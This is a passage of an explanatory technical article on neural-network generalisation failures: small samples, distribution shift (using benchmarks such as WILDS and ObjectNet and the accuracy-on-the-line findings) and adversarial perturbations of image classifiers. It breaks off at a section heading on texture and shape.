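# Why neural networks generalise poorly under distribution shift and from small training sets, and how this relates to adversarial fragility

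## Three kinds of failure and how they are defined

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples. Nearly all current AI uses neural networks. Generalisation is a trained network's ability to handle inputs that were not among its examples. This is the purpose of training, since the examples, such as labelled photographs, already come with the correct answers.

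Neural networks can fail to generalise in three ways. A network trained on too few examples may do badly on new inputs of the same kind. A network trained on plenty of examples may do well on those inputs but badly once the data change, for instance when a hospital buys a different scanner. And a network may get an input right but then get it wrong after someone deliberately alters it by an amount too small for a person to notice. In each case the network seems to have learned something other than what its makers intended. But the failures may not share a cause, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Telling them apart takes some simple mathematics.

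### Learning from a sample

Take an imaginary classifier that tells cows from camels. It is a function $f$ that takes a photo $x$, which to the network is a long list of brightness values, and returns a label. The true label is $y$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on the mistake: close to zero if the network is confident and right, large if it is confident and wrong. Training collects $n$ labelled photos and nudges the weights, over and over, in whatever direction brings down the average loss:

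$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is the ordinary way to train a network, and most methods for making networks more robust modify this formula.

We expect a low average error on old photos to carry over to new ones because we assume that all the photos are drawn independently from the same distribution $P$, a fixed process that produces pairs of photo and label with fixed frequencies. New photos from $P$ are called in-distribution (ID), and photos from any other process are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

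If the assumption holds, a test set of photos held back from training can give a reliable estimate of a classifier's error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, for a classifier fixed before the $m$ test examples are drawn, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. With 10,000 test photos, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. With 100 photos and a margin of five points, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

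The training photos do not come with the same guarantee, because training picks the network to suit them. Suppose the classifier sees ten photos, and each photo has a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no features (the animal faces left, there is a cloud in the corner), each as random as a coin flip. The chance that at least one of these features matches the labels on all ten photos is about 62%. With thirty photos it is about one in a million. The general version for error rates covers a training procedure that chooses among $K$ candidate classifiers. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every candidate's training error lies within

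$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K)+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. More candidates make the bound worse, though only logarithmically, and more examples make it better. For real networks the set of candidates is so vast that bounds from this kind of counting are often empty, as Zhao notes, and they should not be read as forecasts.

Standard benchmarks satisfy the same-distribution assumption more or less by construction. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs from the web in 1,000 classes. MNIST, an older set, contains handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky,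 Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." It also destroys the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next, which one would want to know before using the network on a new writer's digits.

### The three quantities

Write $Q$ for some distribution other than $P$, and $\delta$ for a change that an attacker adds to the input. The attacker may use any change whose size, in some agreed measure, is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Then the three things that can go wrong for a model $f$ are that one of these is large:

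$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

$$R_{P,\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the examples a distribution can produce, weighted by their probability. So $R_P$ is the expected loss on the training distribution, $R_Q$ is the expected loss on another distribution, and $R_{P,\varepsilon}$ is the expected loss on the training distribution when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

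The cow-and-camel classifier can fail in all three ways. Suppose its makers train it on forty photos in which all the camels happen to face left. The network learns to classify animals by the direction they face. Its average training loss $\hat R_n$ is tiny, but $R_P$ is large. Enough additional photos from $P$ would fix this, because some would show camels facing right.

Now give the makers 100,000 photos. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. In the thought experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, the network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels, and it misses cows on sandy beaches. Here $R_P$ is small and $R_Q$ is large, where $Q$ is a distribution with more beaches in it. Grass really does go with cows in $P$, so another 100,000 photos from $P$ would leave the problem where it was. (A feature like the grass, which goes with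 the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere, is a spurious feature.)

This happens with real cows too. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photos through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on wildlife photos from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new photos from camera locations in its training data, and 41.04% of photos from new locations in the same region.

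In an example of the third failure, the network correctly labels a photo of a cow on grass. An attacker then adds a faint pattern, invisible to a person, and the network labels the resulting adversarial example "camel". The background is still grass, and apart from the pattern the photo is an ordinary draw from $P$. In this failure, $R_P$ is small but $R_{P,\varepsilon}$ is large.

Zhao writes $R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in loss when the distribution changes from $P$ to $Q$. It can be negative, because the new data may be easier. The worst-case loss $R_{P,\varepsilon}$ is never below $R_P$, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. If we treat the attacked photos as their own distribution, an attack is a special case of distribution shift. Unlike the shift caused by a new hospital scanner, this shift depends on the model, because the attacker uses $f$ to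 construct it. Retraining the network therefore changes the distribution of attacked photos.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The usual classification asks which part of the distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ has changed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each input occurs, $P(X)$ | the label each input gets, $P(Y\mid X)$ | the training photos show the animals by day, the new ones by night |
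| Label shift | how common each label is, $P(Y)$ | what each class looks like, $P(X\mid Y)$ | half the training photos are camels, and 95% are at a desert reserve |
| Concept shift | the label an input gets, $P(Y\mid X)$ | nothing in particular | one team filed llamas under "cow" for want of anything better, the next files them under "camel" |

Papers define "concept shift" differently. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) notes that the term sometimes means any distribution shift, but uses the narrower meaning in the table. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a stricter definition that also requires $P(X)$ to stay the same.

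The beach cow doesn't quite fit this scheme. A cow on a beach is still a cow, so the label of every complete photo is unchanged and the shift is a covariate shift. But for a network that uses only the background, the rule has changed, because sand used to mean camel and now often means cow. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a second classification that deals with this directly. It considers only the features that do not determine the label, which excludes the animal's shape but includes the background. Let $z$ be a value of such a feature, such as a type of background, with frequency $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in testing.

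Diversity shift is the appearance of values that one side lacks, as when the test photos include snow and the training photos have none. Correlation shift is a change in the link between a value and the label, among values that both sides share, as when sand goes from mostly camels to mostly cows. The measures are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

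where $S$ holds the values found on one side only and $T$ the values found on both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. If a fifth of the test photos show snow, and every other background occurs on both sides, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0.1. If both sets are half grass and half sand, and cows make up 90% of the grass photos in training and 10% in testing, with sand the other way round, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8.

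The irrelevant features of real photos are not labelled, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two datasets apart and measure diversity shift and correlation shift on the features it learns. They classify the camera-trap photos as having mainly diversity shift. Their clearest case of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, in which the digits are red or green and the strong correlation between colour and label reverses between training and testing.

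Diversity shift raises a difficulty that no training method can remove by itself, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose some region of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in use. Imagine two worlds whose labels are opposite in that region and agree everywhere else. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the same training procedure produces the same network, and that network does badly in the region in at least one of the worlds. Good performance there cannot be guaranteed without some assumption that ties the new region to the old ones. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the standard definition of concept shift has no determinate value where the two distributions do not overlap, because nothing fixes what the old labels would have been. They instead pair each old input with new inputs close to it and compare labels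 across the pairs.

### Attacks and the training that answers them

Researchers usually measure the size of an attack in one of two ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any single brightness value. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), and the common $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every one of them by about 3% of the range from dark to bright. On a scale where the full range is 1, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the range, or all of them equally by less than 1% of it.

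Neither measure is a model of human perception. The definition of $R_{P,\varepsilon}$ also assumes that the label $y$ stays correct for every permitted change, which is not quite true even at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small test with people that roughly a tenth of the images attacked within that limit no longer fit their original label.

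Finding the worst change exactly is out of reach for a large network, so attackers search for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training holds the photos fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the photo to raise it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

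The gradient $\nabla_\delta\,\ell$ shows, for each brightness value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Each step changes every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The step uses only the gradient's sign because the budget limits each value separately, so changing one value leaves the limits on the others unchanged. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On the 0 to 255 scale, with $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=8$, a value that starts at 100 and is pushed up at every step goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

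Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as an attempt to make $R_{P,\varepsilon}$ small, which on a finite sample, with $\theta$ for the weights, means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

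With $\varepsilon=0$ this is ERM again. In practice, the computer takes a batch of photos, runs a few PGD steps on each against the current weights, and makes one ordinary training update on the attacked versions. It then starts over with new attacks, because the update has changed the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies the update if the inner search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

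On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training with seven-step attacks at $\varepsilon=8$, its clean accuracy, on unaltered images, was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, with every image under attack, was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy measured by attack is always an upper limit on the true value, because a weaker attack can miss errors that a stronger one finds in the same network. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, when the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%.

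Adversarial training would expose the cow-and-camel classifier only to images very close to its training photos, such as a cow on grass with a faint pattern added. It would not include a cow on a beach, because replacing the grass with sand changes thousands of brightness values by far more than the 3% limit.

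## How far accuracy falls on shifted data

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep the distribution the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original recipes. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original pictures came from, and two of the researchers took on the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class, and kept 10,000.

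Every model's accuracy fell on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly triples its error rate. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop too large to be due to chance on 10,000 photos.

The obvious suspect was reuse of the old test sets. Researchers had tuned their networks on the same test photos for the better part of a decade, and may have fitted quirks of those photos. If so, newer models, with more tuning behind them, should gain little on fresh photos. The opposite happened. In percentages, the new accuracies followed

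$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}\approx 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-72.7\quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}\approx 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2\quad\text{(ImageNet)}$$

so each point gained on the old photos came with more than a point on the new ones. (Reuse could still have cost every model the same amount, which this comparison can't detect.)

The remaining possible cause was the photos themselves. Recht and colleagues recorded each photo's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The original ImageNet photos averaged 0.71. The new test set averaged 0.73, and models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on a second version, which averaged 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on a third, made of the photos workers picked most often. All three versions had correct labels and came from the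 same pool of photos.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the accuracy loss on the matched version to the matching itself, which let in photos that were less clear than the originals. The matching used frequencies based on about ten workers, which are noisy. If the pool holds many unclear photos, some will get a high score by chance and enter the new test set as if they were clear. Measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this bias left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The less clear photos were still correctly labelled, though, and in a small test on CIFAR-10 by Recht and colleagues, people did about equally well on the old pictures and on the new ones that were hardest for models.

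### Posed objects, corrupted photos and new hospitals

Other test sets shift the data on purpose. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions for the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. The photos include chairs lying on their sides, for example, while photos on the web mostly show chairs upright in a room. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photos of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113, leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

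Some of that loss came from clutter in the scene. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, gave the networks only the object instead of the whole photo and recovered around 10 to 15% of the loss, but a large drop remained. He also found that many ObjectNet photos are hard for people.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to ImageNet's validation photos, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classifies 76.1% of the clean photos correctly and an average of 39.2% of the corrupted ones.

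Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption $c$ by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 made 77% as many errors as AlexNet, compared with 55% as many on clean photos. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption added, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

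Averaging over severities can also hide a sudden drop in accuracy. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to MNIST digits in ten equal steps and trained networks on the clean digits and the first step. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50s that did best at the fourth step averaged 97.4% accuracy there, but 84.0% at the fifth and 54.8% at the sixth, so testing only at the fourth step would have missed the drop.

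The shifts that matter in practice are usually messier. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed benchmark, collects ten datasets whose shifts arose in real applications. Six of them appear below, with scores for ordinary training (ERM).

| Task | Shift | Score used | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection in tissue images | a hospital not in the training data | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
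| Animal species in camera-trap photos | new cameras | F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | later years | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxicity of online comments | from all comments to the worst-served demographic group | accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | from all reviewers to those at the 10th percentile | accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
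| Code completion | new code repositories | accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The F1 score penalises both missed animals and false alarms. The largest gap, for toxic comments, compares an average with the worst group, which also occurs in the training data. The tumour detector is closer to the usual worry about medical AI, because its error rate more than quadrupled at the new hospital, from 6.8% to 29.7%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists differences in tissue staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory practice as sources of a hospital "signature" in the images.

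Accuracy can also differ between two datasets because one is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked for this by training a second model on a mixture that included the new distribution, then testing it and the original model on the same photos. The second model did well, so the photos were not too hard in themselves. But the figures in the table don't measure how often real shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several real shifts that caused almost no drop, including changes of location in driving footage.

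### Robustness beyond accuracy

If a new training method raises accuracy on shifted photos, it may just have produced a better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They took 78 ordinary ImageNet models and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on shifted photos from accuracy on standard ones. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

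$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 85% accuracy on standard photos get 74% on shifted ones, and ordinary models with 80% get 68%. Retraining one of the 85% models with a new method changes its scores to 80% on standard photos and 72% on shifted ones. Its effective robustness is 72 − 68 = 4 points, the amount by which it beats ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues call the change in its accuracy on shifted photos relative robustness, which here is 72 − 74 = −2 points. A method is useful only if both numbers are positive.

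A model can have high effective robustness, meaning it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on unshifted data predicts, and still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and scored each model on the neighbouring frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. But those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on this test than the ordinary version, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy on unshifted data so much.

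They tested 204 models in 213 conditions, which covered corruptions, attacks and seven natural shifts. Synthetic tests, such as adding fog to photos, are quicker to create than new datasets, but they mostly couldn't stand in for tests on natural shifts. Across the models trained in non-standard ways, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set was 0.24. Robustness to attacks had effectively no correlation with it (−0.05).

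These correlations call for some caution because effective robustness on the rebuilt test set barely exceeded two points among the more accurate models, and a quantity that hardly varies is unlikely to correlate with anything. Still, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions from the other natural shifts. The clearest exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points on it, so adversarial training did raise its accuracy on these images.

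Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. Later models trained on captioned web images, such as CLIP, did much better on natural shifts, but *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found no such resilience to synthetic shifts.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary models follow a trend relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to find out how often such a trend holds. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

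The points fall closest to a straight line after a change of scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain from 97% to 98% is a bigger achievement than one from 50% to 51%. The probit scale stretches the top and bottom of the range to allow for this. It replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

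$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+v$$

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple picture of how such a line could arise. Suppose each photo has a difficulty $\tau$ and each model a skill $s$, and the model gets the photo right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy works out at

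$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill. So the probit-scaled accuracies on two test sets are linearly related, even if one set is much harder.

Many real shifts fit a line like this closely. The fit is commonly measured by $R^2$, which is 1 when every point is on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 with added fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The fit was weaker for camera-trap images. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line with an $R^2$ of 0.881, and models without that pretraining followed another with an $R^2$ of only 0.536.

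Miller and colleagues trained networks on random samples of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training images. Networks trained on smaller samples were less accurate on both the original and the shifted test sets, but they stayed on the same line. Taori and colleagues found the same when they cut ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32. More photos from the same distribution thus improved accuracy on shifted photos about as much as expected from the line, and added no effective robustness.

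Why would so many different models agree? Miller and colleagues suggest an answer in a toy setting with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs of each class form a round cloud with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift moves the centres to $y(a\mu+b\,r)$, where $r$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to $c\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the accuracies satisfy

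$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{w\cdot r}{\|w\|}$$

The first term is the same line for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the random direction $r$ aligns with $w$. In high dimensions, two independently chosen directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the overlap $w\cdot r/\|w\|$ is typically about 0.02, so the second term is nearly zero.

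This argument assumes that the shift is independent of the models. An adversary who knows the classifiers can align $r$ with the weights of some of them. The overlap can then approach 1 in magnitude, about fifty times its typical value, and classifiers with equal ID accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on the shifted data. In this toy model, a natural shift and an attack may move the data by the same distance but have very different effects.

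The argument also assumes that the clouds keep their shape. A violation of this assumption could explain the failure on CIFAR-10 with ordinary random noise, where $R^2$ was 0.44. That noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in real photos tend to be alike. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations as the photos, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues also saw the trend break down under corruptions that disturb fine detail, such as pixelation. They tested several other measurable properties of networks as predictors of OOD accuracy, but none was consistently the best.

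The worst failure was on the tumour images. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Since some models did as well at the new hospital as at the training hospitals, harder images can't explain much of the drop shown in the table.

### When the line disappears

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, checked how general the line is. They started from nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on other image datasets, varying the learning rate, the training time, the alterations applied to the training images and the number of examples. This produced over 31,000 networks, which they tested on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets drawn from 36 datasets. Four patterns turned up:

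- On some pairs OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line.
- On others the points formed a vertical line. The networks had almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, and very different OOD accuracies.
- A horizontal line near zero appeared where nothing the networks had learned carried over.
- The rest were shapeless clouds.

The ranking of networks was mostly random from one OOD dataset to another. This suggests that the vertical lines don't come from ID data so easy that good and bad networks score alike, since the same networks should then rank highest on every OOD dataset. Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose. Of the measures taken on ID data, plain accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, and accuracy under attack added little. They advised practitioners to keep maximising ID accuracy.

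Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In principle, accuracy on shifted data can fall as accuracy on the training distribution rises. If grass means cow in training and camel in testing, a network that relies more on the grass will do better on the training distribution and worse on the test distribution. To look for real cases, they took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on the tumour images from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, longer retraining went with slightly higher accuracy at the training hospitals and lower accuracy at the new one. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse patterns, to different extents.

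The disagreement comes from which models are plotted. Wenzel and colleagues compared many finished networks, while Teney and colleagues followed individual networks from one training pass to the next. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Both can be right, because they bear on different decisions. ID accuracy is a fair guide for choosing between architectures on many datasets, though it is useless on some. It can also lead people to stop training a given network at the wrong time. The size of this second problem is harder to judge. With ordinary training, the slopes on the tumour images covered a narrow range of ID accuracy. They became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added a penalty that forces copies of the last layer to rely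 on different features, and few people would deploy a classifier trained that way. However, ordinary methods produced a clear trade-off on two of the other datasets.

Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on another shifted dataset predicts OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, September 2026) tries to predict OOD accuracy without data from the new distribution. The method extracts the part of a network that recognises each class, then checks whether that part stays the same across domains and distinct from the parts for other classes. Across 48 networks on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three older measures of similarity between networks. The proof that the score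 ranks networks correctly assumes that a network with higher OOD accuracy also has a higher score, which Banerjee and colleagues support with experiments on three benchmarks.

### Pathology models in 2026

The tumour detectors in WILDS were fairly small networks trained on one dataset. Pathologists now have foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve of these models and, for comparison, two older ResNets. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a single layer on top to recognise cancer.

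Researchers imitated a shift by sorting the images into clusters according to how similar their representations were in a network, then keeping whole clusters out of training. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). Compared with an ordinary random split, AUC fell by an average of 0.02 on the mildest of four datasets and 0.23 on the worst. The stronger foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while some of the smaller foundation models and the ResNets lost up to 0.36.

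The clusters only stand in for hospitals, so these numbers don't measure performance at a new hospital. Part of the 0.23 loss also arises because the dataset's ordinary split puts images from the same patients and slides in both the training and test sets, which makes the ordinary score too high.

In a second test, which was closer to an attack, Yajnik and colleagues searched for the most harmful setting of each of eleven realistic alterations, within a limit that they gradually loosened. Rotation, cropping and blur did little harm, and the AUC averaged over all the limits was roughly 0.8 to 1.0. Changes to the stain reduced the average to between 0.6 and 0.75. Noise, brightness and compression reduced it to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is about as good as guessing. Larger models did better in both tests, but only up to a point. Resistance to the alterations levelled off somewhere between 300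 and 600 million parameters, and models with more than a billion did no better on the held-out clusters than those with about 600 million.

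## Why networks fail outside their training distribution

If a tumour detector's score drops 20 points at a new hospital, researchers can't tell why from the drop alone. To find causes, they mostly build artificial tasks in which they know which features matter and can change one thing at a time.

### Spurious features

Suppose the cow-and-camel network can use two rules. The background rule (grass means cow, sand means camel) is right on 95% of the training photos. The shape rule is right on only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of all training photos, with the background rule right on 9.5% and the shape rule right on 4.5%. A network that must choose between them therefore makes the fewest training errors by always following the background rule.

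On balanced test data, where each animal stands equally often on grass and on sand, the background rule scores 50% and the shape rule still scores 90%. Training worked as intended, because ERM minimises error on the training distribution, and the background rule has the lowest error there.

If the shape rule were always right, though, it would have the lowest error, and this argument would no longer explain why a network uses the background. Many real tasks are closer to this case, since people can usually identify an animal without seeing the background.

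Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training set.

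| Ordinary training | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 pass | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |

A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, and the network scores close to that after one pass through the training set. With more training, it classifies every exception in the training set correctly, but only 60% of new ones. It has probably memorised some of the exceptions by details that don't carry over to other photos. So part of this failure comes from too little data, because the network had only a few dozen examples of the rare group.

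*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset, and most of the training methods it compared lost accuracy.

How much a classifier uses a spurious feature also depends on how easy that feature is to detect through noise. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) models each feature as a noisy measurement. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the core feature is centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the spurious feature is centred on +2 or −2, with a sign that matches the label 95% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the best linear classifier is then 98% accurate where the spurious feature matches the label and about 28% accurate where it doesn't. If the core feature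 is instead centred on ±2 and the spurious feature on ±1, with the same 95% match, the accuracies are 99% and 94%.

### Texture and shape

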